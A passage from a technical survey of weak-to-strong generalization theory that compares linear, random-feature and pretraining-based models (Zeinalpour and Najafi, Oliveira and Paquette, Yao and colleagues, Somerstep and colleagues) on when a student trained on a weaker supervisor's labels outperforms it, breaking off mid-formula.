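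Leakage arises when a student's feature mixes information available to the supervisors with information that isn't. In Li and Cai's example, the truth is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other. One supervisor has access only to u and the other only to v, and each learns its part correctly. The student has a single feature, proportional to u − v + 2z. Trained on the first supervisor's labels, it learns (u − v + 2z)/6, which contains z/3 even though neither supervisor has access to z. The supervisor's error is 5 in both worlds, but the student's is about 4.83 in the first and 7.5 in the second. Disclosing each supervisor's error and ε wouldn't help distinguish the worlds, since these are also the same in both.

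Exact training rules are found mostly in testbeds. A supervisor fitted to a finite sample satisfies its equation only approximately, and a fine-tuned language model has no known linear equation of this kind. Li and Cai bound the effect of small deviations but acknowledge that the equations can't be verified with unlabelled data.

### What clean labels cost

A modest number of true labels is often enough to estimate the one missing average. The simplest way is to score both models on the same labelled examples and subtract one mean squared error from the other. Random noise in the labels adds the same amount to both scores on average, so it cancels. This works for any two fixed models, including deep networks, as long as nobody used those labels to train or choose the models.

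The number of labels needed to tell whether a gain is positive or negative depends mainly on how close the gain is to zero. In Li and Cai's simplest design, with label noise of standard deviation 1, their formula implies that about 1,100 labels are enough to get the sign of a gain of 0.1 right 95% of the time, while a gain of 0.01 takes about 108,000. They also prove that, for any method, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gain.

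With several supervisors, the number of labels needed also depends on whether their students discard similar functions. Li and Cai simulated 2 to 256 supervisors and counted the labels needed to get every sign right with 90% probability. The number stayed at about 100 to 110 when all the students discarded the same function, and rose from 175 to 749 when they discarded unrelated ones.

Choosing the best weights for m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student has. The expected extra error from imperfect weights is roughly σ²d/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise, n is the number of labels and d is the effective number of unknowns. Known training rules can reduce d. In simulations with d equal to 2, 4 and 8, the extra error was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times σ²/n.

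These figures assume that the labelled examples cover the inputs that matter, and a random sample may not. A group that makes up one in a thousand inputs is missing from about 37% of random samples of 1,000. If the true values in that group are large, it can contribute as much to the average error as a common group does. Li and Cai construct problems that have identical average squares and correlations but need very different numbers of labels, because the important inputs are rare in some of them.

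### How far the argument reaches

The formula D − ε holds only for a student that projects onto its reachable functions. Li and Cai's more general results cover other linear learners on frozen features, such as ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent, but the penalty or stopping time must be fixed in advance. The learner is no longer linear if either is chosen anew for each set of weak labels, or if the whole network is fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

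Even a linear learner can behave quite differently from a projection if it shrinks its outputs. Suppose the truth is 1 and the student learns to output half of its supervisor's output. A supervisor that outputs 2 produces a perfect student, while a supervisor that correctly outputs 1 produces a student that outputs 0.5. D − ε doesn't account for the error that shrinkage removes in the first case or the error it adds in the second.

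These results cover only squared error. Li and Cai leave cross-entropy and similar losses open, and their experiments are synthetic. The basic ambiguity doesn't depend on linearity, though, because the expansion of (W − T)² − (S − T)² holds for any functions W and S, however they were trained, and always contains a term that depends on T.

### Unidentified or merely expensive

At least some of the assumptions behind weak-to-strong theory can be measured in natural data wherever clean labels exist. The gain is not identified without labels, but with them it is an ordinary average that is often easy to compute.

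Realizability is much harder to check. A student trained on plenty of true labels has a test error of ε plus the label noise, and here there is no second model whose error can be subtracted to cancel the noise. Enough labels would separate ε from the noise, because they would eventually determine the average label at every input, which is the truth. Several independent labels for the same input would also help, by giving an estimate of the noise. Expansion is somewhere in between in difficulty, and Lang and colleagues' check on real reviews combines the dataset's labels with an approximation.

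If the annotators who supply the "clean" labels share a systematic bias, even infinitely many labels determine only the truth plus that bias, and the gain measured against them may have the wrong sign. A planted concept avoids this problem, along with sampling error and the problem of rare inputs, because the experimenter can compute the true label for any input. On the tasks that motivated Burns and colleagues, where no person can reliably supply the right answer, clean labels may be unobtainable, in which case the stronger claim is close to correct.

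## Linear and random-feature models whose errors can be calculated exactly

In Charikar and colleagues' theory, the student outperforms its supervisor because it can't express part of the supervisor's error. In most of the models below, the student can express everything the supervisor has learned, including its mistakes, so a student trained to convergence on unlimited weak labels would copy its supervisor. If the student still does better, something must have kept it from fitting the labels fully, such as too few labels, a penalty on large weights or an early end to training. These models are simple enough that the errors of both supervisor and student have formulas, so a theorist can remove one of these restrictions and recalculate the gain.

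### Why the errors have formulas

Suppose the truth is a weighted sum of p independent Gaussian inputs, where input i has variance λᵢ and true weight βᵢ. A model that has learned the weights bᵢ has an average squared error of

Σ λᵢ(bᵢ − βᵢ)²

so nobody needs a test set once the weights are known. The difficulty is that the weights depend on the training examples, which are random. In high dimensions this randomness largely averages out, and the error settles near a value that depends only on the variances, the true weights, the number of examples and the noise in the labels. Mathematicians call this value a deterministic equivalent. For linear regression without a penalty, the calculation starts by solving

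Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν) = n

for a cutoff ν, where n is the number of examples. Each term is close to 1 for an input whose variance is well above ν and close to 0 for one well below it. The sum therefore roughly counts the directions that n examples can pin down.

A random-feature model is a neural network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. Its output can be a nonlinear function of the input but is linear in the trained weights, so its error can be calculated in a similar way to a linear model's. The number of neurons limits how many directions the model can learn.

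### Two-stage regression, step by step

Zeinalpour and Najafi analyze a case in which the student has no built-in advantage. The supervisor and student use the same features and training rule, with no penalty or early stopping.

1. The supervisor gets n noisy true labels, with n smaller than p. Many sets of weights fit these labels perfectly, and it takes the smallest. It therefore makes two kinds of error: it misses the part of the truth that its n inputs don't reveal, and it fits the noise as if it were signal.
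2. The supervisor labels m fresh inputs, without any further noise.
3. The student takes the smallest weights that fit those m labels. This amounts to projecting the supervisor's weights onto the m-dimensional space spanned by the new inputs.
4. The student inherits the supervisor's error in the directions it keeps, and loses both truth and error in those it discards.

If m is at least p, the student discards nothing and copies its supervisor exactly, so it can improve on the supervisor only if m is smaller than p. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove this in two lines.

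The calculation is easiest when all inputs have the same variance. Averaged over the new inputs,

student's error = (m/p) × supervisor's error + (1 − m/p) × error of always predicting zero

The student then beats its supervisor only if the supervisor is worse than always predicting zero. In an example with p = 100 and n = m = 50, the truth is scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. If the label noise has variance 0.2, the supervisor's error is about 0.70 and the student's is 0.85. If it has variance 1, their errors are about 1.52 and 1.26, so the student beats its supervisor, but both do worse than predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi rule out any gain over the supervisor when the variances are equal. This is correct in their scaling, where the signal grows with p and the noise does not.

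With unequal variances, the random projection tends to keep high-variance directions, where the supervisor is more reliable. Zeinalpour and Najafi give input i the variance i^(−α). They describe a gain for an intermediate range of m, but that range depends heavily on α. If α is between 1 and 2, the student gains whenever m is a fixed fraction of p, however close that fraction is to 1. If α is between 2 and about 2.41, the fraction has to exceed a critical value. Without a large enough p-sized sample, no fixed m is enough for a gain as p grows if α is between 2 and 2.5 and the noise is sufficiently low.

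When m is large but still tiny compared with p, most of the supervisor's error lies in directions the student can't resolve, so it acts like fresh noise in the student's labels. The smallest-weights fit turns label noise of variance V into an error of (α − 1)V, which equals V at the dividing line, α = 2. The student's error is therefore 80% of the supervisor's at α = 1.8 and 120% at α = 2.2.

The noise level also matters, because the student gains by removing noise. For α below 2, the smallest m that gives a gain grows as the noise shrinks. At α = 1.8, the low-noise formula implies that halving the noise variance multiplies this minimum m by about 2.4.

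These thresholds come from deterministic equivalents, so Zeinalpour and Najafi compared them with 1,000 simulated runs at p = 400 and n = 200. The table shows the values of m at which the gain changes sign.

| α | Noise variance | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 3.7 and 28.4 | 2.5 and 29.1 |

The formula's values for p = 400 follow the correct pattern, but the first two thresholds are about 12% too low. The limit for fixed m and infinite p is much less accurate in the first row, where it predicts 24.5.

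In the last row, the student gains at very small m, loses in between and gains again above m = 28. Both gains are less meaningful than they seem because the supervisor does worse than always predicting zero. By the standard formula for this kind of regression, the supervisor's error at that noise level is about 4, compared with about 1.5 for predicting zero. Near each threshold the student's error is also about 4, so it also does worse than predicting zero. The gain in the second row is real, since the supervisor's error is only about 1 at a noise variance of 0.5.

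### Early stopping and the square of the supervisor's error

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues introduced a model in which early stopping is the only restriction on the student. The supervisor and student are both random-feature networks. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons but unlimited true labels, so its error comes only from its limited size. The student is far wider and learns from the supervisor's labels by gradient flow, an idealized form of training in infinitely small steps. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student stopped at the right time has a lower error than the supervisor, but that the student's error can't be of a smaller order than the square of the supervisor's error.

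Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show when the student reaches this limit. Some elementary geometry explains where the square comes from. Scale the target so that its average square is 1, and let r be the supervisor's error. The best-trained supervisor is the projection of the target onto the functions it can represent. It consists of two parts:

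- the target itself, shrunk by the factor 1 − r, which on its own would leave an error of r²
- a remainder unrelated to the target, with an average square of r(1 − r)

The errors from the shrinkage and the remainder add up to r. If r is 0.1, they are 0.01 and 0.09. A student that learns the shrunken target and stops before it learns the remainder has an error of 0.01. It can't do better, because gradient flow from zero never overshoots its labels and so can't undo the shrinkage.

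The student can separate the two parts only if it learns them at different speeds. Oliveira and Paquette take inputs on a sphere in d dimensions and build targets from spherical harmonics, which are patterns ordered by degree (degree one is linear, degree two is quadratic). The student learns low degrees first, while most of the supervisor's remainder is in degrees near the limit of what it can represent.

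Suppose the target has degree two and the supervisor has d⁵ neurons, which gives it an error of order d⁻³. The outcome depends on when training ends:

| Student stops after learning | Training time, up to logarithms | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Degree two | d³ | d⁻⁶, the square of the supervisor's |
| Degree four | d⁵ | d⁻⁵ |
| Degree six | d⁷ | d⁻³, the same order as the supervisor's |

If training stops before the student has learned the degree-two components, its error remains large however good the supervisor is. The student's error is also no lower in order than the supervisor's if the supervisor has too few neurons to represent the target.

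When a target has several parts, the best stopping time can be a compromise. If the same target includes a degree-four part with an average square of order d⁻⁵, no stopping time gives the student an error of lower order than d⁻⁵. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's degree-four errors. A supervisor with only d³ neurons can't learn a degree-four part at all. If that part has an average square of order 1/d, it limits the accuracy of both models, and early stopping improves the error by at most a constant factor.

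Oliveira and Paquette prove these statements about the deterministic equivalents. Extending them to the actual networks relies on an assumption called Gaussian universality, that the network's features can be treated as if they were Gaussian. They compared the formulas with simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, using 32, 32 and 8 random supervisors respectively, and report a close match. This is decent evidence for the square in the simplest case, but the dimensions are small for a claim about how errors scale as d grows.

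### Supervisors with too few features

Zeinalpour and Najafi remove early stopping from a linear version of Medvedev and colleagues' model. The ground truth depends only on a small group of high-variance coordinates, and the rest are low-variance background. The supervisor and student each receive their own random combinations of the coordinates. The supervisor again has unlimited noiseless labels, so all its error comes from having too few features. The student trains to convergence on m labels from the supervisor.

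Here the student gains only if it has more features than its supervisor, a condition that Zeinalpour and Najafi derived from the formulas rather than assumed. But having more features doesn't guarantee a gain. For example, with 400 coordinates, 20 of which carry the signal, a supervisor with 16 features and a student with 320, the asymptotic formulas predict a gain for roughly 45 to 143 weak labels, no gain between 143 and about 649, and a gain for any larger number.

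When there are fewer labels than student features, the scarcity of labels filters the supervisor's error. Once labels outnumber features, the limited number of features filters the error instead, and additional labels only make the student's estimate more stable. The fit is very unstable when the numbers of labels and features are about equal.

Simulations with 200 runs matched the formulas closely except around that unstable point. In a second configuration, the upper range started at 1.71p according to the asymptotic formula, 1.83p according to the formula for p = 400, and 1.90p in the simulations. Zeinalpour and Najafi also ran a negative control in which the scarcer resource stayed below the number of signal coordinates. The formulas predicted no gain anywhere in this control, and the simulations showed none.

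### Penalties and scaling exponents

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study when a student's error shrinks at a faster rate than its supervisor's as both get more data. A student with half its supervisor's error may still improve only at the same rate. A model's scaling exponent is the number g for which its error shrinks like n^(−g), where n is the supervisor's number of true labels. Both models are random-feature networks with a penalty on large weights.

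Suppose the feature variances fall like 1/k², the target's squared coefficients fall like 1/k³, and both models have plenty of neurons. A supervisor that learns the first K directions misses the rest of the target, which adds an error of order 1/K². It also fits noise, which adds about 1/n per direction, or K/n in total. The best compromise is K = n^(1/3), which gives an error of order n^(−2/3).

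A supervisor trained on n true labels with almost no penalty learns roughly n directions, and its noise error doesn't shrink as n grows. A student trained on the supervisor's labels can use a larger penalty and learn only n^(1/3) directions. It then inherits the noise in those directions alone, so its error is of order n^(−2/3). With a thousand times as many true labels, the student's error falls by a factor of about 100.

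Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that for these formulas the exponent can improve only if the student learns fewer directions than the supervisor, in order of magnitude. If noise dominates the supervisor's error and the supervisor isn't optimal, some student always improves the exponent. The exponent can also improve even without label noise when the supervisor's error comes mainly from its limited features, but then the student needs more neurons than the supervisor and the target must be sufficiently smooth. No student can achieve a better exponent than an optimally tuned supervisor.

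They also prove an absolute bound on the difference between the student's actual error and the error the formula predicts. At best, this bound shrinks like one over the square root of the smallest sample size or network width. In the example above, the predicted error of n^(−2/3) eventually becomes smaller than the bound, so the proof doesn't establish that rate. The proof does cover some cases with slower rates, including cases where the supervisor doesn't improve with more data. Wu, Chen and colleagues conjecture a stronger bound, relative to the predicted error.

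Their simulations support the formulas beyond the range of the proof. With 20,000-dimensional Gaussian features and 25 runs per setting, they found excellent agreement in three cases: a noisy supervisor that never improves, a supervisor trained on clean labels, and an optimally tuned supervisor that no student outperforms. The researchers also estimated the variances and target coefficients from a large dataset of handwritten digit images, and the formulas then matched experiments on those images.

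### Filtering noise during training

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Each example is used only once, and the step size shrinks over time. Models trained this way learn high-variance directions first. The student inherits the supervisor's full error in the directions it has learned, and a much reduced error in the others.

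As an example that ignores constants and logarithms, suppose the supervisor has 10,000 true labels and the feature variances fall like 1/k². The supervisor learns about 100 directions, each of which adds 1/10,000 to its error, for a total of 0.01. If the true function depends only on the first 5 directions, the student does best under the formula by learning about 12. It inherits an error of 0.0012 from these and about 0.0003 from the rest. If it goes on to learn 100 directions, its error rises back to about 0.01.

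Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the student gains once it has enough weak labels, if both models can represent the truth and the truth lies in a limited number of leading directions. They also prove that with optimal stopping, the PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor gets more true labels. These results rest on upper bounds, so unlike Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas, they don't give exact thresholds. In a synthetic test with 100 coordinates, where the truth depended on between 1 and 50 of them, the student's error was lowest partway through training. Early stopping helped most when the truth depended on few coordinates.

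### Learning from labels that look like guesses

The most extreme gain comes from a classification model in Wu and Sahai (2025), *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. The true label is the sign of one hidden direction among a very large number of Gaussian features. A small group of features, including the hidden direction, has higher variance than the rest. The supervisor has access to only a subset of the student's features, and the high-variance group stands out less in that subset.

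The supervisor fits n true labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, and the student fits a much larger number of weak labels in the same way. As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, the level of guessing. Wu and Sahai prove that the student's accuracy also approaches 50% if there are too few weak labels, but that under certain scalings it approaches 100% once there are enough.

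The supervisor's weights point very slightly towards the truth, and the rest of their length is spread over a great many other directions. The student's features amplify the important directions, so a fit with small weights relies on them more. The fit still has to use the other directions to reproduce every weak label, including the mistakes, but each contributes so little that together they barely affect predictions on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting.

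In some regimes, the same student trained on the n true labels would do no better than chance. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding high-variance directions without labels, also fails there. The almost random weak labels therefore contain information that the student couldn't get from its features alone. But this is a limit theorem about a gap between chance and perfect accuracy, and it relies on the student's features already emphasizing the right direction.

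### Which restrictions are necessary

| Model | What is planted | What is assumed | When gain appears | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, shared features | Power-law variances, random true weights, label noise | Same features and training rule, no penalty or early stopping | Enough weak labels, but fewer than p | m ≥ p, or too few labels at low noise |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, random features | Truth on a few high-variance coordinates, no noise | Supervisor has unlimited true labels, student trains to convergence | Student has more features, and m is in the right range | Student has no more features, or too few labels or features to recover the signal |
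| Medvedev and colleagues | Random first layers for both models | Unlimited labels, very wide student | Training stops at the right time | Student trains to convergence |
| Oliveira and Paquette | Target of known degree | The same, plus Gaussian universality | Supervisor can represent the target, and the student stops before copying its errors | Stopping too early or too late, or a supervisor that is too small |
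| Wu, Chen and colleagues | Power-law variances and target | Penalty on large weights in both models | Exponent improves if the supervisor is poorly tuned and the student learns fewer directions | Supervisor is optimally tuned |
| Wu and Sahai | Hidden direction that sets the label | Both models fit their labels exactly, student's features emphasize the truth more | Enough weak labels | Too few weak labels |
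| Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Truth in a few leading directions | Both models can represent the truth | Student has enough labels and learns few unnecessary directions | Student learns as many directions as the supervisor |

Neither early stopping nor an explicit penalty is necessary, because students in the first two models and in Wu and Sahai's model improve on their supervisors without either. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, a student that never stops training copies its supervisor, but it has unlimited neurons and weak labels, so nothing else restricts it.

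In these models, whether the student must be larger than its supervisor depends on where the supervisor's error comes from. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model, the error comes mostly from noisy labels, which a student of the same size can partly filter out, so the student needn't be larger. In their second, the student must be larger because the error comes from a shortage of features. Wu, Chen and colleagues' two routes to a better exponent differ in much the same way. When noise dominates and weak labels are unlimited, their student even has to be narrower than its supervisor, because only its width then limits how much it learns.

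In Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model, adding weak labels eventually eliminates the gain, because the number of labels can catch up with the number of features, and the student then copies its supervisor. In Wu and Sahai's model, adding weak labels produces the gain, and the student never reaches the point of copying because the number of features grows faster than the number of weak labels. Under Wu, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for large samples, the experimenter can avoid the problem by reducing the step size as the number of labels grows, so that the student doesn't learn more directions.

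Oliveira and Paquette's student can reach the square of its supervisor's error, even when the supervisor has the best possible weights for a fixed number of neurons. Wu, Chen and colleagues instead tune the supervisor's penalty and number of neurons optimally for a fixed number of true labels. They prove that no student can then improve on the supervisor's error exponent, because the supervisor has no avoidable error large enough to affect it.

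## Planted directions and the role of pretraining

The students in the previous section could outperform their supervisors without any pretraining. In most of the models below, the experimenter sets the student's prior knowledge with a number, such as how closely its starting direction matches the truth or how small a space it has to search. The experimenter can then ask how much prior knowledge, if any, a gain requires.

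### A student that starts at a chosen angle

In their 2026 paper on pretraining, Yao and colleagues plant a concept that depends on one hidden direction. Each input is a list of 200 Gaussian numbers. The true output is f(z) = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along the hidden direction. The supervisor applies the same f along a direction 60 degrees from the true one, so the correlation between the two directions (the cosine of the angle) is 0.5. The student also applies f, so it only has to learn the direction. It takes one gradient step for each new weakly labelled example.

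Principal component analysis (PCA) stands in for pretraining. The inputs have 16 times as much variance along one dominant direction as along any other, so PCA finds that direction almost perfectly from 10,000 unlabelled examples, and the student starts from that direction. The experimenter sets the student's prior knowledge by choosing ρ, the correlation between the dominant direction and the true one. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues start the student directly at a chosen correlation with the true direction.

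A student that starts too far from the direction behind the labels stalls because f has no linear or quadratic trend when z has variance 1. If the student's direction has correlation c with that direction, their outputs have an average product of 6c³, so the pull between them is proportional to c². Two random directions in 200 dimensions have a correlation of only about 0.07, where noise from single-example steps swamps the pull. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that a randomly initialized student makes no progress, even on true labels, if the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension.

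The table shows the four starts in the second experiment, which ran for 2,000 steps. Distance is 0 for identical directions, 1 for the supervisor and 1.41 for unrelated directions.

| Starting correlation | Angle from truth | Starting distance | Best correlation between start and supervisor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 1.34 | 0.51 | Never passes the supervisor |
| 0.4 | 66° | 1.10 | 0.59 | Passes it in a separate run, at learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.001 |
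| 0.7 | 46° | 0.77 | 0.75 | Improves quickly, levels off, then slowly falls back towards the supervisor |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 | 0.91 | Same as for 0.7 |

The students that start at 0.7 and 0.9 are closer to the truth than their supervisor before they train on any labels. The student that starts at 0.4 is a better test because it begins farther from the truth than its supervisor. In the separate run, its learning rate was 10 to 100 times higher than in the main experiment.

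The fourth column follows from geometry. Without a dominant input direction, the student moves on average along the shortest arc from its start to the supervisor's direction. If the student's starting error and the supervisor's error are unrelated, as random errors in 200 dimensions nearly are, part of the arc is closer to the truth than either end. The student improves by averaging two independent errors, but loses that improvement if it moves all the way to the supervisor's direction. A student that starts at 0.1 adds almost nothing to the average, so it would barely improve even if it didn't stall.

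### Problems with using ρ as a measure of pretraining

In the experiment that varies ρ, the student trains for only 30 steps and beats its supervisor only when ρ is above a threshold. Some threshold was inevitable, because even a student that never trained would be closer to the truth than its supervisor whenever ρ exceeded 0.5. At ρ = 1, the student starts at the truth and can't improve.

Raising ρ gives the student a better start, but it also makes the task easier by giving the concept a linear trend. The variance of z is 1 + 15ρ², and the average slope of f is 45ρ². The theory requires this slope to be zero, which is true only if the dominant direction is unrelated to the truth. At ρ = 0.5 the slope is already about 11, which is a strong trend.

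A smaller distance also doesn't always mean a smaller error. At ρ = 0.7, the untrained student is closer to the true direction than the supervisor is, but inputs vary so much along the student's direction that cubing them produces very large outputs. If the supervisor's error is unrelated to the dominant direction, the student's average squared error is about 25,400, compared with 5,900 for the supervisor and 7,600 for always predicting zero. At least before training, a plot of distances would therefore show the student as better than the supervisor, even though its error is more than four times as large.

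Yao and colleagues also varied other parts of the setup. When the dominant direction was too faint for PCA to detect, the student stayed at a distance of about 1.41 regardless of ρ. Better supervisors produced better students, but even a very good supervisor couldn't make up for a poor starting point. At learning rates above about 0.01, students with a good starting point also ended up at a distance of about 1.4.

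### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns a region around the truth, made up of all directions whose correlation with it is at least τ. Inside this region, the true loss is shaped like a bowl with the truth at the bottom. If w is the student's direction after T steps and v is the true direction, then

average of ‖w − v‖² ≤ qᵀ(2 − 2τ) + (1 − qᵀ)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes in high dimensions. Here μ measures how steeply the bowl curves, φ how much the weak labels can distort the average gradient, and G the noise in single-example gradients. The step size is δ/d in d dimensions, and q = 1 − δμ/d is slightly below 1. As T grows, the weight shifts from the starting error to a floor that depends on the step size and the supervisor's bias.

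The theorem has four main conditions:

- PCA can detect the dominant direction.
- The dominant direction is close enough to the truth to put the student inside the region.
- The supervisor's distortion φ is at most μ√((1 − τ)/2).
- The step size is small enough.

The student then stays inside the region with high probability. But the bound on the student's distance from the truth doesn't include the supervisor's distance, so it implies a gain over the supervisor only if the supervisor is further from the truth than the bound allows the student to be.

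The guaranteed region is also small. Yao and colleagues calculate a radius of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three example functions, though their simulations suggest that the real region extends to about 50 degrees. The theorem doesn't strictly cover z³ − 3z, because it requires bounded derivatives. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the function behaves like a bounded one over typical inputs.

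### Does the stalled start show that pretraining is necessary?

The stall comes from the training method. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cite earlier results showing that transforming the labels can reduce the number of examples needed to find a hidden direction. For a cubic like this one, plain gradient descent needs on the order of d² examples, while a suitable transformation reduces this to roughly d.

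A simple transformation of the data can approximately recover the direction behind the labels without pretraining, using as many examples as the stalled run. The function z³ − 3z stays between −2 and 2 unless z is outside that range, and then it has the same sign as z. One can therefore keep only the examples with labels above 2 or below −2, reverse the sign of the inputs with negative labels, and average the inputs. With 2,000 examples and no dominant direction, this keeps about 91 examples, and their average has a correlation of about 0.85 with the direction behind the labels.

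This procedure finds the truth with true labels, but with weak labels it finds the supervisor's direction, because those labels contain no other information. Someone who knows only that the truth is 60 degrees from the supervisor has no reason to favour one side over another, so the best guess is the supervisor's direction. In this model, a reliable gain does require information from somewhere else, and pretraining is the only other source. A better optimizer wouldn't help, because the weak labels lack the necessary information.

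### Knowing the subspace but not the direction

Awano and Suzuki give the student less precise prior information. Their true output is a reward (a score for a response) that sums contributions from several tasks. Each task's contribution depends on one hidden direction within its own subspace of s dimensions. The student has the subspaces but not the directions, so a smaller s means more prior information. In their simulation, a random direction has a correlation of about 0.03 with the hidden one if drawn from the full 1,024 dimensions, and about 0.09 if drawn from the 128-dimensional subspace.

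The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The supervisor is a smaller network that specializes in one target task. Its neurons point almost exactly along that task's direction, and it knows nothing about the other tasks. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student draws an input, nearly always from the target task's subspace.
2. The supervisor scores it, and the algorithm clips the score y to a small range and replaces it with y·eʸ.
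3. Every neuron in the student's first layer takes a gradient step towards fitting the transformed score.

For small y, y·eʸ is approximately y + y². The y² term gives the labels a quadratic trend that the original function lacks, so the pull becomes proportional to the correlation c. In the simulation, the pull without the transformation would be proportional to c³. Ignoring constants, the transformation makes the pull 128 times stronger at the typical starting correlation.

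Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target neurons learn the hidden direction in about s^(3/2) steps, regardless of the total number of dimensions. The proof requires the supervisor's errors and the share of inputs from outside the target subspace to both be at most of order 1/√s, and the target function to be even (f(−z) = f(z)). They call this eliciting latent knowledge because pretraining supplied the subspace and weak labels are enough to pick out the direction within it.

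However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain on the target task, because under it the student's alignment error shrinks only to about the size of the supervisor's errors. In the simulation, the student's successful target neurons reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the hidden direction, compared with about 0.995 for the supervisor's neurons, judging by the small amount of noise added to them. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its supervisor because it learns the target task while keeping its knowledge of the other tasks, which the supervisor never had.

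That knowledge is safe if the other tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward, and if those neurons overlap little with the target subspace. In the simulation, the two tasks' directions had a correlation of 0.3. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the second task's neurons still had a correlation of about 1 with their own direction. Under ordinary fine-tuning on the target task's true labels, the second task's neurons drifted to a correlation of about 0.8 with the target direction. The target neurons still hadn't converged after 20 million steps of this fine-tuning.

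The second task's neurons lose their direction because they start closer to the target than the target neurons do. Their correlation with it is 0.3 instead of 0.09, so a pull proportional to the cube of the correlation is 39 times as strong. The second task also has eight times as many neurons, which weakens the pull on each, but the pull on each is still about five times as strong.

This comparison provides little evidence about how weak labels differ from true ones. The ordinary fine-tuning drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and didn't transform the labels. A perfect supervisor would also satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the same procedure would work with true labels. Awano and Suzuki describe the difference as purely algorithmic and expect that explicit regularization could prevent the forgetting.

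These results show that knowing the subspace is sufficient for fast learning, but not that it is necessary. Without it, ordinary training on true labels can still find the direction, but needs on the order of d³ examples for the simulated function. The results also cover only the directions of first-layer neurons. They leave open whether the student's actual rewards for the other tasks survive training of the second layer.

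### Choosing among concepts the student already has

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo et al., 2024) models pretrained knowledge as a mixture of concepts, such as the personas a language model can adopt. Each concept is a linear function of the input, and the student gives each a weight. The target is one of these concepts, and the supervisor uses a flawed version of it. In the paper's example, a small model that has to talk like a pirate names the wrong actor in a film, and the student should copy the persona but not the mistake.

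They model ordinary weak training as fitting the weak labels while staying close to the pretrained student. The result is a blend of the supervisor and the average of the student's concepts. Both are biased, so the blend is too, and more labels don't remove the bias.

Suppose the student has four equally weighted concepts whose coefficient vectors, β₁ to β₄, are unrelated and have length 1. The truth is β₁, and the supervisor is 0.8β₁ + 0.6u, where u is unrelated to all four concepts.

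| Solution | Squared distance from the true coefficients |
|---|---|
| Pretrained average of the four concepts | 0.75 |
| Supervisor | 0.40 |
| Best blend of the two | 0.33 |
| Weighted average of the concepts closest to the supervisor | 0.03 |
| Refined labels, with 90% of the weight on the right concept | 0.013 |
| Single concept closest to the supervisor | 0 |

Weak training improves the result in this example from 0.40 to 0.33, but it can't get any closer to the truth. Restricting the answer to weighted averages of the student's concepts does much better, because none of those concepts contains u. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this restriction improves the labels if the truth is such an average. But they note that nobody can read the separate concepts out of a language model, so they propose label refinement as a practical substitute. The student's prompt contains several weakly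 labelled examples, from which it infers the concept and answers new questions. Its answers then replace the weak labels for training.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that refinement overcomes the limits of ordinary weak training, but in this model the refined labels are still biased. With a limited number of examples, the student can't fully identify the concept, so its refined labels slightly reflect the wrong concepts. In the table, 10% of the weight is spread evenly over the other three concepts. Generating more refined labels doesn't help, because they all have the same bias. *Limitations of Refinement Methods for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

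Identifying the mixture would fix both methods. A learner who knew the separate concepts, and knew that one of them was true, could choose the one closest to the supervisor. In the example, this recovers the truth exactly, even though every label is somewhat wrong. It works only if the supervisor is closer to the right concept than to any other, which Somerstep and colleagues' assumptions allow for.

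Pretraining must also have supplied the right concept. If β₁ were missing, the weighted average closest to the supervisor would have a squared distance of 1.33, more than three times the supervisor's. Yao and colleagues similarly interpret the 2025 paper as showing that a student without the relevant concepts can't select the right behaviour from biased labels. Pretraining is therefore necessary for methods that choose among existing concepts, but this doesn't prove that every possible method needs it.

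### Learning a hard signal from random weights

The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) starts from small random weights and has no pretraining. Each input has three patches in random order, two with signals and one with noise. Each class has an easy signal that always looks the same and a hard signal that can appear with a plus or minus sign. An input can contain only easy signals, only hard signals or one of each.

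The supervisor is a linear convolutional network that applies the same weights to every patch and adds the results. If it responds positively to a hard signal, it responds negatively to the same signal with its sign reversed, so it gets half of the hard-only inputs wrong. The student is a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative values, so it can use separate filters for the two signs. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 30% of the inputs are hard-only, so the best possible supervisor is about 85% accurate. The trained supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%.

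As in Shin and colleagues' account of overlap, the student learns the hard signal from inputs that contain both signals. With scarce data, the student fits its training labels mainly by memorizing the noise. Whether it also learns the hard signal depends on the quantity

n·p²·h⁴ / (σ⁴d)

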